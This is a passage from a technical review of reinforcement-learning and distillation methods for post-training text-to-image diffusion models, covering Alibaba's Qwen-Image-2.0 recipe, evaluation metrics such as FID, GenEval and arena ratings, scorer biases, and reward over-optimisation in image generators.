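An image with a 60% chance of a grade of 4 and a 40% chance of a 5 gets a reward of 4.4, so two images with the same most likely grade can receive different rewards. For prompt agreement, a missing object or a wrong count caps the score, however well the rest of the image matches the prompt.

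A separate network computes the face-identity reward from numerical descriptions of faces. Xu and colleagues added it because the vision-language model missed small changes that make someone look like a different person. The portrait reward was trained partly on attractiveness ratings, so it steers the image model towards the annotators' taste in faces.

### Absolute scores or pairs

Xu and colleagues compared two ways of training a reward model for visual quality. In the pointwise version, annotators scored single images from 1 to 5, and training minimised the squared difference between the predicted and human scores. In the pairwise version, annotators chose the better of two images for the same prompt, and training used the Bradley-Terry loss. Both versions used the same vision-language model and images from the same pool of generators. Reinforcement learning with the pointwise reward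 produced finer textures and fewer artefacts.

The published evidence is a set of sample images for three prompts, without scores or votes. Annotators who scored single images looked only at quality and realism, while those who compared pairs had to put prompt agreement first, then distortion, then texture and beauty. The label format may therefore not explain the whole difference.

Xu and colleagues argue that absolute scores carry more information than pairwise choices, since a choice between two excellent images gives the same kind of label as a choice between two poor ones. However, their reinforcement learning subtracts each group's average reward, so the absolute level cancels out. Any benefit must come from more accurate score differences between images for the same prompt.

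*Pref-GRPO* (2025) recommends pairs for a different purpose, to compute rewards during reinforcement learning. Reward models such as HPSv2 often give similar images nearly the same score, and a policy trained to maximise that score will favour any increase, even one caused by the reward model's bias. The paper proposes comparing the images in a group with each other and using each image's win rate as its reward. This doesn't contradict Alibaba's finding, because the criticism is of scoring images one at a time during reinforcement learning, whatever labels the reward model learned from, and HPSv2 itself learned from pairs.

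### Choices made after failures

Most earlier experiments trained a small LoRA correction, but Xu and colleagues trained the full model. They made several of their choices in response to problems.

When Alibaba's team used classifier-free guidance both to generate the training images and in the loss, the images eventually became incoherent. When they left it out of both, the rewards rose steadily, but the model lost its knowledge of artistic styles and celebrities' faces. They suggest that the base model needs guidance to express everything it learned in pretraining. They therefore generate images with guidance but train only the prediction made with the prompt. This gives the reward models well-formed images to score and reduces the computation needed for each update. DiffusionNFT's developers had trained without any guidance, but they judged the results by automatic scores, which can rise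 even as a model loses knowledge, as they did in Alibaba's experiment.

An ODE sampler generates each training image in 40 steps. Training on all 40 led to reward hacking within a few iterations, so Xu and colleagues train on only some of them, mostly the noisy steps where the layout takes shape. This probably gives the model fewer chances to raise its score through surface detail. The approach may not work everywhere, because extra weight on noisy steps made image quality collapse sooner in the GRPO-Guard experiments.

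The base model generates a group of images for each candidate prompt. The pipeline keeps the prompt only if the gap between the highest and lowest rewards exceeds a threshold, because a group with nearly equal rewards gives little training signal. This filter also removes prompts on which the model always fails, so the model can learn the skills they require only through easier prompts.

The program normalises each reward within its group before combining them:

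A_i = Σ_k w_k (R_{k,i} − μ_k) / σ_k

μ_k and σ_k are the group's mean and standard deviation for reward k, and the weights w_k add up to 1. Suppose two edits of a portrait score 2 and 4 for following the instruction, and 0.9 and 0.7 for preserving the face. Adding the raw scores gives 2.9 and 4.7, so the face score has little effect on the total. After normalisation with equal weights, both edits have an advantage of 0. DanceGRPO combines its rewards in much the same way.

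The reward weights also vary with the type of prompt. The portrait reward counts for more on portraits, and prompt agreement counts for more on lettering, which helps keep the pictures from all drifting towards one style.

The recipe can't be reproduced exactly, because Xu and colleagues don't give the group size, the selected steps or the weights. They also present the losses of both Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT without stating which they used. The ODE sampler suggests a loss closer to DiffusionNFT's, since Flow-GRPO's needs random steps.

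### Merging the specialists by distillation

Training for generation can make a model worse at editing, and the reverse. Xu and colleagues merge their two specialists by on-policy distillation, in which the student learns from the noisy images that it produces itself:

1. The student, which starts as a copy of the base model, runs its sampler on a generation prompt or an editing request, and the program stores every noisy image along the path.
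2. The program loads the teacher for that task and calculates its velocity at each stored image.
3. The student's weights change to bring its velocities closer to the teacher's.

The loss is

L = E Σ_n ‖ v_θ(x_{t_n}, t_n, c) − v_teacher(x_{t_n}, t_n, c) ‖²

D-OPSD trains in much the same way, but with a copy of the student as the teacher.

A bound on the distance between two flows explains why this loss is reasonable. Start the student and the teacher from the same noise, and let δ_t be the distance between their noisy images at time t. The gap between them can grow for two reasons. The networks may predict different velocities at the student's image, and e_t is the size of that difference. The teacher's velocity may also differ between the student's image and its own. If the teacher's velocity changes by at most L_t per unit of distance, the gap grows no faster than

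e_t + L_t δ_t

as t falls from 1 to 0. Adding up this growth and averaging over starting noises gives

W_2 ≤ exp( ∫ L_t dt ) · ( ∫ E[e_t²] dt )^½

where W_2, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest root-mean-square distance that the student's images would have to move to match the teacher's distribution. The exponential factor depends only on the teacher, so training can lower the bound only by reducing e_t along the student's own path. The bound may be very loose, though. If L_t averages 5, the factor is about 148.

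*DiffusionOPD* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) and *Flow-OPD* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derive nearly the same loss from the KL divergence between the student's and the teacher's SDE steps. This divergence is Flow-GRPO's KL penalty with a specialist in place of the base model. *DiffusionOPD* also shows that a policy gradient with this divergence as its reward would give the same average update with more noise, so minimising the divergence directly is better.

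Alibaba's teacher models use guidance and the student does not, so the student learns to produce guided images with one network pass per step instead of two. *Rethinking Classifier-Free Guidance in On-Policy Diffusion Distillation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies students that keep both passes but have to match only the combined prediction. At a guidance scale of 2, the combined prediction is twice the prediction with the prompt minus the prediction without it. If the prediction with the prompt is off by 1 and the prediction without it is off by 2, the errors cancel at this scale but leave an error of −2 at a scale of 4.

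This ambiguity was harmless when teacher and student shared the same blank prompt. It became a problem when the teacher's blank-prompt prediction also used a reference image that the student never received. Separately matching the prompted prediction and its difference from the blank-prompt prediction solved the problem. Alibaba's student makes only one prediction, so such errors can't cancel, but it learns a fixed guidance strength.

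### Distillation compared with mixed training

A simpler alternative is to train one model on generation and editing together, using all the rewards. Xu and colleagues found that this improved on the base model, but that distillation gave sharper details and preserved faces better during editing. Their evidence for this comparison is again a selection of images.

Fang and colleagues report numbers for a similar comparison on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They used public Flow-GRPO models as teachers for GenEval, text rendering and PickScore, and sent each prompt to the matching teacher. Another teacher, tuned for image quality, constrained the student on every prompt.

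| Model | GenEval | Text accuracy | DeQA | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 0.59 | 4.07 | 21.6 |
| GenEval teacher | 0.94 | 0.65 | 4.01 | 21.5 |
| Text teacher | 0.64 | 0.92 | 4.06 | 21.7 |
| PickScore teacher | 0.51 | 0.69 | 4.22 | 23.2 |
| Mixed rewards | 0.73 | 0.83 | 4.33 | 21.8 |
| Mixed rewards, starting from merged weights | 0.84 | 0.86 | 4.18 | 21.9 |
| Flow-OPD, starting from merged weights | 0.93 | 0.93 | 4.31 | 23.1 |

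The distilled model roughly matches each specialist on that specialist's own test. Part of its lead over ordinary mixed training comes from starting with the teachers' merged weights, which also helped mixed training. The mixed baseline may also be weaker than it should be. Fang and colleagues describe it as using three rewards, but its GenEval and text scores equal those of a run that added DeQA as a fourth. With three rewards, the scores had been 0.82 on GenEval and 0.86 on text. Combining rewards doesn't always fail, since the DiffusionNFT model trained on five rewards in stages did about as well as Flow-OPD on both tests.

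### What the finished model gained

Alibaba's model improved its score from 55.23 to 57.84 out of 100 on Qwen-Image-Bench, which scores images using a judge model trained on artists' ratings. Creative generation improved most, by 6.7 points, followed by real-world fidelity, by 4.3. Aesthetics and prompt agreement rose by only about 1.6 points each, although both had their own rewards. This put the model just above Seedream 5.0, at 57.22, and well below GPT Image 2, at 64.69. Some of the researchers who worked on the model also developed the benchmark.

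Votes from outside users are better evidence. In public arenas, users choose between anonymous images from two models. The model's Elo rating rose 78 points for generation, from 1115 to 1193, and 93 points for editing, from 1256 to 1349. These gains correspond to winning about 61% and 63% of direct comparisons with the earlier version. But the starting rating for generation is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues reported an arena rating of 1168 for Qwen-Image-2.0 in April, and Xu and colleagues don't explain why their "before" rating is 53 points lower.

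The scores compare only the base model with the finished one, so they don't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of distillation. Xu and colleagues also report no measure of variety among images generated from the same prompt.

Zhao and colleagues used distribution matching distillation to make a version of Qwen-Image-2.0 that generates images in four steps. They name the base model as the teacher but show the distilled model's images beside those of the model trained with reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether the distilled model inherited the preference gains.

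### When a better teacher makes a worse student

In November, Chow, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such mergers quantitatively in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation in Diffusion Models*. They combined generation and editing specialists on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Z-Image, then scored the students on 13 tasks, including some kinds of edit the students had not trained on. Depending on the method, model and budget, the student improved on its starting point in 4 to 12 of the 13 tasks. These students started from specialists that had already lost some skills, whereas Alibaba's started from the base model.

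The ranking of methods depended on whether they were compared at equal training time or equal data. With equal training time, DanceOPD, which queries the teacher at few points along each path, won the most tasks in three of four settings, while DiffusionOPD, which queries it at many points, did so with equal data. Going from one query per path to four halved the number of updates per hour but made each prompt more useful for training. Alibaba's loss queries the teacher at every step, which makes most sense when prompts are scarcer than computing time.

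Chow and colleagues also trained students from different teachers for the same task. The table gives each model's score on that task.

| Task and base model | Student's start | Supervised teacher | RL teacher | Student of supervised teacher | Student of RL teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing text, Z-Image | 3.35 | 4.01 | 5.14 | 5.05 | 4.59 |
| Local edits, Stable Diffusion | 5.27 | 5.47 | 5.80 | 5.56 | 5.41 |
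| Combining images, Stable Diffusion | 5.30 | 5.00 | 5.62 | 4.84 | 5.50 |

For text and local edits, the reinforcement-learned teacher was stronger than the supervised one but produced a weaker student. Each reinforcement-learned teacher had trained on a single task, and all 12 of the editing teachers trained this way did worse than their supervised counterparts on unfamiliar edits. In the local-edit experiment, the reinforcement-learned teacher's student scored 1.46 on unfamiliar edits, while the supervised teacher's student scored 2.54. For combining images, the supervised teacher was worse than the student's starting point, and the reinforcement-learned teacher was the better choice.

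Chow and colleagues therefore recommend teachers that outperform the initial student on their own task and have kept their other skills. Alibaba's editing teacher is broader than these specialists because it trained on many kinds of edit with two rewards. Its arena rating also rose, which makes widespread damage to its editing unlikely, though it could still have become worse at rare requests.

Mixed training did better here than in Alibaba's comparison. When rewards were available during training, joint reinforcement learning kept the broadest range of skills. With one set of rewards, it improved general generation by 5.5% and general editing by 6.6%. DiffusionOPD scored another 2.6% higher on general editing and needed only the frozen teachers, so distillation is most attractive when good specialists already exist or their rewards are no longer available.

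### PrefixOPD: choosing when to query each teacher

Chow and colleagues found that editing and generation benefit from the teacher at different times. In editing, the first step after pure noise determined about 80% of the final direction of change. In generation, late steps mattered more, because the usual schedule for Stable Diffusion 3.5 makes them up to 5.75 times as long as early ones.

Their method, PrefixOPD, queries the editing teacher at that early step and the generation teacher at late ones. Training treats the noisy images as fixed, so nothing after the last query affects the update, and the program can stop there. This cuts the student's network passes per edit from 11 to 2. PrefixOPD also exaggerates what the editing teacher learned:

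v_target = v_teacher + 0.25 (v_teacher − v_start)

where v_start is the velocity predicted by the student's starting model.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PrefixOPD took 8.6 GPU-hours, compared with 15.5 for DanceOPD. The average score on three editing tasks rose by 15.5%, from 1.81 to 2.09 out of 10, which is still low. Across all eight editing tasks, the improvement was 9.3%. The generation score rose from 0.69 to 0.72. Querying the editing teacher earlier accounted for 84% of the gain on the three editing tasks.

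For generation, PrefixOPD concentrates on late steps, whereas Alibaba's reinforcement learning concentrates on early ones. Alibaba's developers were trying to prevent reward hacking, and distillation from a frozen teacher has no reward model to exploit directly. The best timing also depends on the sampler. When Chow and colleagues made all the steps equally long, querying the teacher early worked slightly better than querying it late.

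## How results are measured and why the measures disagree

A model's GenEval score can rise while its DeQA score falls, as happened in the Flow-GRPO run without a KL penalty, because GenEval measures an image's content and DeQA measures its technical quality. Other disagreements are harder to explain because nearly every automatic measure relies on another neural network, which makes its own errors.

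### Distance from real photographs

FID passes real and generated images through an image classifier and compares the two sets of features. It summarises each set by its mean μ and covariance Σ:

FID = ‖μ_real − μ_gen‖² + Tr( Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½ )

Very different sets can have the same mean and covariance. In the earlier example where an "image" was a single number, either −1 or 1, the mean was 0 and the variance 1. If that number were the feature, a generator that drew from a bell curve with the same mean and variance would get a perfect FID of 0 but would almost never produce a valid image.

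Fréchet inception distance (FID) doesn't take prompts into account, so shuffling the captions among the generated images would leave the score unchanged. It also measures how closely generated images match real photographs, whereas preference tuning deliberately moves away from them. FID is most useful for distillation, where the aim is to reproduce a distribution.

### Learned preference scores

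ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and HPSv3 predict which image people would choose. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) compares the data behind them, and *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) compares the instructions voters received.

| Scorer | Comparisons | Voters | Basis for choosing | Underlying network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
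| ImageReward | 137,000 | Annotators | Prompt agreement, fidelity, harmlessness | BLIP |
| PickScore | 584,000 | Users of a web application | Personal preference | CLIP |
| HPSv2 | 798,000 | Annotators | Aesthetics, prompt agreement, quality | CLIP |
| HPSv3 | 1.17 million | Annotators and Midjourney users | Aesthetics, prompt agreement, coherence | Qwen2-VL |

Average agreement among annotators was only 59.9% in HPSv2's dataset and 76.5% in HPSv3's. For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues kept only the annotated pairs where confidence in the choice exceeded 95%. This filter removes careless votes, but also pairs on which people's tastes differ.

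These scorers also respond to sampling settings. *Guidance Matters* (2026) reports that raising SDXL's guidance scale from 5.5 to 20 increased the HPSv2 score for "An astronaut riding a horse" from 31.5 to 32.6, even though the image began to degrade. Over the same range, average HPSv2, ImageReward and CLIPScore all rose, while PickScore and the aesthetic predictor did not rise consistently. Scores probably rise because voters often choose colourful images that match the prompt closely, and strong guidance produces such images.

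The study then re-tested eight methods that change how a model samples. Each method shifts the noise prediction partly in the same direction as guidance, and the size of that part gives the method an effective guidance scale. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, the best method, Z-Sampling, beat ordinary guidance in 90% of HPSv2 comparisons, but in only 74% when ordinary guidance ran at Z-Sampling's effective scale of 13.5. Averaged over five scores, six of the eight methods won at most 52% of comparisons once guidance was matched. Tuning can raise a model's scores through the same effect if it teaches the model to imitate strong guidance.

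### Testing a model on a relative of its reward

Researchers often train on one preference score and report another as independent evidence. Suppose the two scores are

training score = q + s + a

test score = q + s + b

where q is real quality, s is a bias that both scorers share, and a and b are errors specific to each. A higher test score shows that q + s has risen, but the whole increase could be in s.

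The automatic scorers share several sources of bias. PickScore and HPSv2 are both fine-tuned from CLIP (*From Preferences to Prejudice*, 2025). HPSv3 uses a different network, but its dataset extends HPSv2's and reuses its prompts. Ma and colleagues also used real photographs to represent the top of the dataset's quality range, keeping the tenth in each category that the aesthetic predictor scored highest. A model tuned on the aesthetic score could therefore have an advantage on HPSv3.

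Kim and Sim found that ordinary AlignProp training lowered PickScore. If they had reported only HPSv2.1, which is closely related to the training reward, the training would have looked successful.

### Whether GenEval's detector still agrees with people

GenEval checks images for its 553 prompts with an object detector trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and uses CLIP to check the colours. *GenEval* (2023) reported 83% agreement with people, not far below the 88% agreement between pairs of annotators.

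*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the check on eight generators, with three people judging every image. The table shows the percentage of images that passed for six of the generators when the prompts were not rewritten.

| Generator | GenEval | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
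| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval's object detector makes more errors on images from newer generators, and these errors change the ranking. Gemini scores lower than Bagel on GenEval but more than five points higher than Bagel in human ratings. One cause is that newer models draw objects in ways that are rare in COCO. In one case, the detector labelled a correctly drawn dining table as a bench. GenEval's position rule also rejects some correct images, such as a suitcase under a table, because the two objects overlap too much.

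*EPIC* (2026) supports the same conclusion. GenEval had failed 227 images from one system, and GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of them. The audit covered only failures, so it doesn't measure how many of GenEval's passes were wrong.

Tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium score 0.95 or more on GenEval, while Gemini scores 0.75. To score that high, a model's images have to be correct and also easy for GenEval's detector to recognise. Some of the training probably taught the models to make images easier to detect, as when one model learned to draw a purple bear in a form the detector accepted. The large gains on position and counting are still real, since the base model often got these wrong, but differences between 0.95 and 0.98 mean little.

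The problem here is the detector's age rather than the use of detectors. *NegT2IBench* (2026) describes a newer detector-based test with 1.24 billion parameters whose scores match human judgements about as well as those of vision-language judges with 8 to 38 billion.

GenEval 2 uses harder prompts with three to ten elements each, and by human judgement the best generator got every element right in only 35.8% of images. A vision-language model answers one question per element, and the score is the geometric mean of its confidence in the answers. If three elements receive 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.63 but the geometric mean is 0.43, so one clear mistake lowers the score more. The automatic scores are still too high. Gemini received 44.6 from the model and 31.0 from people, although the model ranked the generators in mostly the same order as people did.

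### Text recognition and vision-language judges

Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026) note in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* that tests of lettering usually rely on a text-recognition program. If the program misreads a word, the test counts it as the generator's spelling mistake, so plain, large letters have an advantage over decorative ones. The score also doesn't measure the rest of the picture, which may be why voters preferred DDRL to Flow-GRPO even though DDRL's text accuracy was slightly lower.

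Vision-language judges can answer almost any question about an image, but early evidence on their accuracy was mixed. *Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text to Visual Generation* (Li, 2024) found that choosing the best of a few images with one such judge, VQAScore, improved human ratings two to three times as much as choosing with PickScore or ImageReward. *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon, 2024) found that several other such judges did not significantly outperform CLIPScore, particularly on difficult errors from real generators.

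Newer judges do better when the questions are specific. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), the automatic evaluation agreed with the majority of human annotators on 95.3% of 365 questions. However, on 117 questions that required finding particular evidence in the picture, agreement was only 68.4% when the judge skipped that step and answered directly. *UniGenBench++* (2025) classified 168 disagreements between people and a Gemini judge, and 53% concerned combinations of objects or relations between them. Post-training on GenEval is meant to improve how generators handle both.

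Automatic judges can also become outdated. Kamath and colleagues found that VQAScore agreed less well with people on images from generators released after the vision-language model it uses. Asking a separate question about each element of the prompt reduced this decline.

### A developer grading its own model

Alibaba's *Qwen-Image-Bench* uses a judge fine-tuned from the company's own Qwen3.6-27B. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained it on more than 130,000 prompt–image pairs labelled by 80 annotators with art-school degrees. At least three annotators scored each image without knowing which model had made it. The judge scores up to 56 criteria as fail, pass or excellent, worth 0, 60 and 100 points.

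Qwen-Image-2.0's gain of 2.61 points on this benchmark is roughly what it would get if one criterion in 23 changed from fail to pass.

Li and colleagues validated the judge by comparing its ranking of 18 generators with that of human experts. The rank correlation was 0.92 with Chinese prompts, which for 18 models corresponds to a typical error of about two places. The tuned Qwen model ranks fifth and its base version would have ranked ninth, an improvement larger than the typical error. But testing how well the judge ranks very different generators doesn't show how accurately it measures a small change to one of them.

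There is also a conflict of interest, because 21 of the 28 people named on the Xu and colleagues report are also named on the benchmark. The benchmark's "Qwen Image 2.0 Pro" has the same scores in every category as the tuned model in that report, so the developers had probably seen how a tuned version scored before they published the benchmark. Li and colleagues also recommend the judge as a signal for optimising models. The training rewards also came from Qwen vision-language models, so the judge and the rewards may share biases even if no one trained on the benchmark.

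Alibaba's benchmark ranks four competitors above the company's own model, and its judge and prompts are public, so outsiders can check the results. These facts make the score reasonable evidence of improvement, but the same gain on a test that Alibaba did not build would be stronger evidence.

### Variety and changed defaults

Diversity measures such as LPIPS increase with any difference between images, even when the images differ because the model ignored the prompt. *EvalGIM* (2024), a software library for evaluation, deals with this by showing diversity alongside realism and agreement with the prompt.

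A model's defaults can also change while its measured variety stays the same. Suppose 80% of the cars a model generates are red and 20% are blue, and distillation reverses the figures. The chance that two cars differ in colour is 32% in both cases. *DefaultShift* (2026) measures such shifts in few-step models by comparing the colours and backgrounds they produce when the prompt doesn't specify any. Naming the colour in the prompt greatly reduced the shift.

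### What an arena rating means

Public arenas convert users' votes into Elo ratings. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected win rate is

P = 1 / ( 1 + 10^(−d/400) )

This is the Bradley-Terry model with a reward gap of about d/174. It gives win rates of 61% and 63% for Alibaba's gains of 78 and 93 points, so users would still prefer the earlier version nearly four times in ten.

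Ratings also have a margin of error, which would be about 22 points either way for a thousand direct votes between two models. Xu and colleagues don't report how many votes their ratings are based on, and two models' arena ratings come mostly from matches against other models rather than each other.

The mix of prompts can affect the result as much as the model does. Suppose a tuned model wins 70% of comparisons on portraits and 45% on lettering. If 80% of the prompts ask for portraits and the rest for lettering, it wins 65% overall, a lead of 108 points, but if those shares are swapped, it wins only half. Alibaba's model improved in all eight of the arena's categories, which makes it less likely that its gain depends on the mix. The voters also matter, because people who choose to vote in an arena may differ from a product's customers.

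Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank images of faces. The participants believed all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Even when comparing two real photographs, they tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher. They did this when asked about image quality, and more strongly when asked about aesthetic preference.

The researchers then used these votes to simulate an arena. Attractive generated faces beat less attractive real ones by 124 Elo points, more than Alibaba's whole gain in generation. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only 12 points, but the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller. Alibaba trained its portrait reward partly on attractiveness, so some of its arena gain may come from more attractive faces, though that can't explain the 93-point gain in 3D modelling.

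### Whose preferences the scorers learn

Mannering and colleagues found the same bias in the reward models. They edited 40 facial attributes one at a time and measured how the scores changed. Attractiveness was the attribute that correlated most strongly with scores from HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64) and HPSv3 (0.52). Its correlation with ImageReward scores was only 0.30, perhaps because ImageReward's annotation instructions put less weight on taste. Generators tuned on human preferences also made faces younger and more feminine, sometimes even when the prompt asked for an unattractive face.

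*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined race and gender by adjusting the starting noise of three fast generators to raise a reward, while keeping their weights fixed. With PickScore, the share of images that a classifier marked as sexual or otherwise unsafe rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. With ImageReward and HPS, on prompts that did not mention race, more than 80% of images that initially showed Black people were classified as White after the adjustment.

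The race and safety labels come from classifiers that make errors, and changing the noise for one image differs from fine-tuning a model, so training may have larger or smaller effects. But the scorers also rated matched images of different groups differently without any optimisation. In pictures of people at work, scores correlated with the real share of women in each occupation. A higher preference score can therefore partly reflect a more stereotypical picture, and averaging scores over prompts hides this.

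### Why published tables mislead

The October 2026 survey by Nahim and colleagues collects results for group-relative methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. It includes methods described earlier and two other variants of Flow-GRPO, called SuperFlow and Smart-GRPO.

| Method | Training reported | GenEval | Text accuracy | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.63 | 0.59 | 21.72 |
| Flow-GRPO | 5,600 steps | 0.95 | 0.92 | 23.31 |
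| TempFlow-GRPO | 3,800 steps | 0.97 | – | – |
| AWM | GPU hours only | 0.95 | 0.95 | 23.25 |
| GRPO-Guard | 1,860 steps | 0.95 | 0.93 | – |
| SuperFlow | 1,846 steps | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.87 on another scale |
| Smart-GRPO | 360 epochs | – | – | – |

Nahim and colleagues warn that the numbers come from separate papers and aren't directly comparable. SuperFlow looks much worse than Flow-GRPO, but it had trained for only a third as many steps. GRPO-Guard seems to match Flow-GRPO three times as fast, but it trained without a KL penalty, and the penalty slows training.

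The table has no column for guidance, although guidance alone more than doubles the base model's GenEval score. It also doesn't show compute, which affected how Chow and colleagues' distillation methods ranked.

Random seeds add further uncertainty. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) estimates that with one image per prompt, seed noise gives a benchmark score a standard error of about 1.3 points on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 on FLUX.2-klein. Averaging four images per prompt halves these errors, but two models would still have to differ by about 1.8 points in the first case or 3.3 in the second before the gap was clearly larger than seed noise.

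### The minimum evidence for a convincing comparison

A claim that one post-training method is better than another needs at least the following:

1. Both methods start from the same base model, and the paper gives the base model's scores at its best guidance setting.
2. The paper reports GPU-hours as well as updates, and shows scores throughout training instead of at one chosen checkpoint.
3. Each model generates several images per prompt, which makes it possible to estimate seed noise and measure variety.
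4. At least one preference score uses different votes and a different underlying network from the training reward. For prompt agreement, people have checked the automatic judge on images from the models under test.
5. People outside the project vote without knowing which model made each image, on prompts that played no part in training. The paper describes the voters and breaks down the results by type of prompt.

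Smaller differences between models take more votes to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of p at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 2/(p − 0.5)² votes, not counting ties. That is roughly 160 votes for a win rate of 61%, 800 for 55% and 5,000 for 52%. These figures assume independent votes, so a thousand votes from a hundred people on the same ten image pairs provide much less evidence than a thousand votes on different prompts.

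## Reward over-optimisation: causes, signs and remedies

A slightly inaccurate scorer does little harm when it only grades finished models, but a model trained on its scores can learn to produce outputs that the scorer overrates. People usually call this reward hacking. The term covers three failures with different causes, so a remedy for one may not fix the others.

### Three failures with one name

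A reward may omit something people care about. GenEval, for example, gives no credit for a convincing background. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports that backgrounds became simpler or disappeared early in training with this reward, even when the requested objects were correct and the detector had made no mistake.

A scorer may also be wrong about what it measures, as when LLaVA accepted a picture of eight turtles as showing six because of the lettering in it. Preference models have similar weaknesses. When *Pref-GRPO* trained FLUX.1-dev with each of two such models as the reward, the images got worse while the rewards kept rising. Training on HPSv2 made the images severely oversaturated from about step 160, and training on UnifiedReward, a vision-language scorer, made them unnaturally dark.

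Diversity can collapse even if every image is scored correctly, because the average reward does not measure variety. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a formal definition of hacking that also leaves out variety. Under this definition, a reward is hackable if the model that maximises it does worse than the base model on the true reward, but the true reward is also an average over single images.

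| Failure | Visible signs | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Missing backgrounds, blur, damaged texture | People rate qualities the reward ignores |
| Exploited error | Oversaturated or dark colours, words in place of objects | People judge the same property as the scorer |
| Diversity collapse | One face, palette or layout for every seed | People look at several images for one prompt |

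In *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024) compared 1,000 faces generated by a base model with 1,000 from a version tuned by DDPO on the aesthetic score. Tuning raised the average score from 5.11 to 5.58 but reduced diversity, with the tuned model's faces clustering around the base model's highest-scoring one. They also switched from the tuned model to the base model partway through sampling and found that tuning had the greatest effect at the noisiest steps.

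Their remedy adds noise to an existing image only partway and applies DDPO from there, so the image supplies the layout and training mostly changes the details. They report more variety than standard DDPO at similar rewards. Alibaba's developers did nearly the opposite, concentrating training on the early, noisy steps to prevent reward hacking. Both choices make sense if early steps control variety and late steps add the surface detail that reward models score inaccurately. In that case, preserving variety may make reward hacking more likely, and preventing reward hacking may reduce variety.

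### What each reward damages

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, January 2026) compares the side effects of several rewards. Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, an autoregressive image generator, so their findings about rewards probably apply more directly to diffusion models than their training details do. Separate runs used HPSv2, an object detector, HPSv2 combined with the detector, and ORM, a vision-language model that judges whether an image matches its prompt. The runs lasted about 3,000 steps, and they tracked eight scores throughout.

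Training on HPSv2 raised the HPSv2 and aesthetic scores but lowered the measures of prompt agreement, and the scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Training on the detector or ORM improved prompt agreement but lowered the preference, aesthetic and DeQA scores. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any reward. The HPSv2 model made vivid, unrealistic pictures, while the detector and ORM models made plain scenes centred on the requested objects. Combining HPSv2 with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the colours stayed oversaturated.

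All four models also produced structural artefacts, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues show that none of the rewards removed these faults, but not that training caused them. Although they describe this as a universal form of reward hacking, the rewards seem to have failed to correct the faults, rather than led the models to exploit them.

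One test of whether scorers detect artefacts used 202 pairs of images, each pair made for the same prompt, with artefacts in only one image. HPSv2 preferred the clean image in 53% of pairs, which is close to chance. ImageReward did best among the existing scorers, at 68% with ties counted as half. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs.

One remedy, ArtifactReward, uses a prompt asking a vision-language model whether the image contains unrealistic artefacts. The reward is the probability of the answer "no". An automatic procedure improved the wording of the question using about 200 labelled images. ArtifactReward chose correctly in 80% of the pairs, though this figure is too high if the pairs overlap with the images used to tune the question.

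The table shows the results of adding it to the training of the 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o graded the images on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require world knowledge.

| Training reward | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPSv2 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPSv2 + ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Detector | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
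| Detector + ArtifactReward | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| HPSv2 + detector | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| HPSv2 + detector + ArtifactReward | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

ArtifactReward made the images more realistic in every case. It also reduced the aesthetic gain from HPSv2, which may partly reflect less saturated colour. But the judge and ArtifactReward are both vision-language models that assess realism, so they may miss the same faults, and there are no human votes to confirm the scores.

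The original rewards also did less widespread damage than the training curves suggest. Even without ArtifactReward, every reward raised all three WISE scores of the smaller, 1-billion-parameter model above those of its base model.

### How a group magnifies trivial differences

Group-relative methods can amplify a scorer's errors because they divide by the group's standard deviation, which enlarges small differences in reward. Rewards of 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73 give the same advantages as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so a given difference in reward counts 20 times as much in the first group.

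An error of 0.01 in one image's score changes its advantage by about 0.04 in the widely spread group and 0.9 in the narrow one. *Pref-GRPO* calls this an illusory advantage and argues that it drives reward hacking. HPSv2's scores were more tightly clustered than UnifiedReward's, and training on HPSv2 went wrong sooner. This fits the argument, though two scorers are a small sample.

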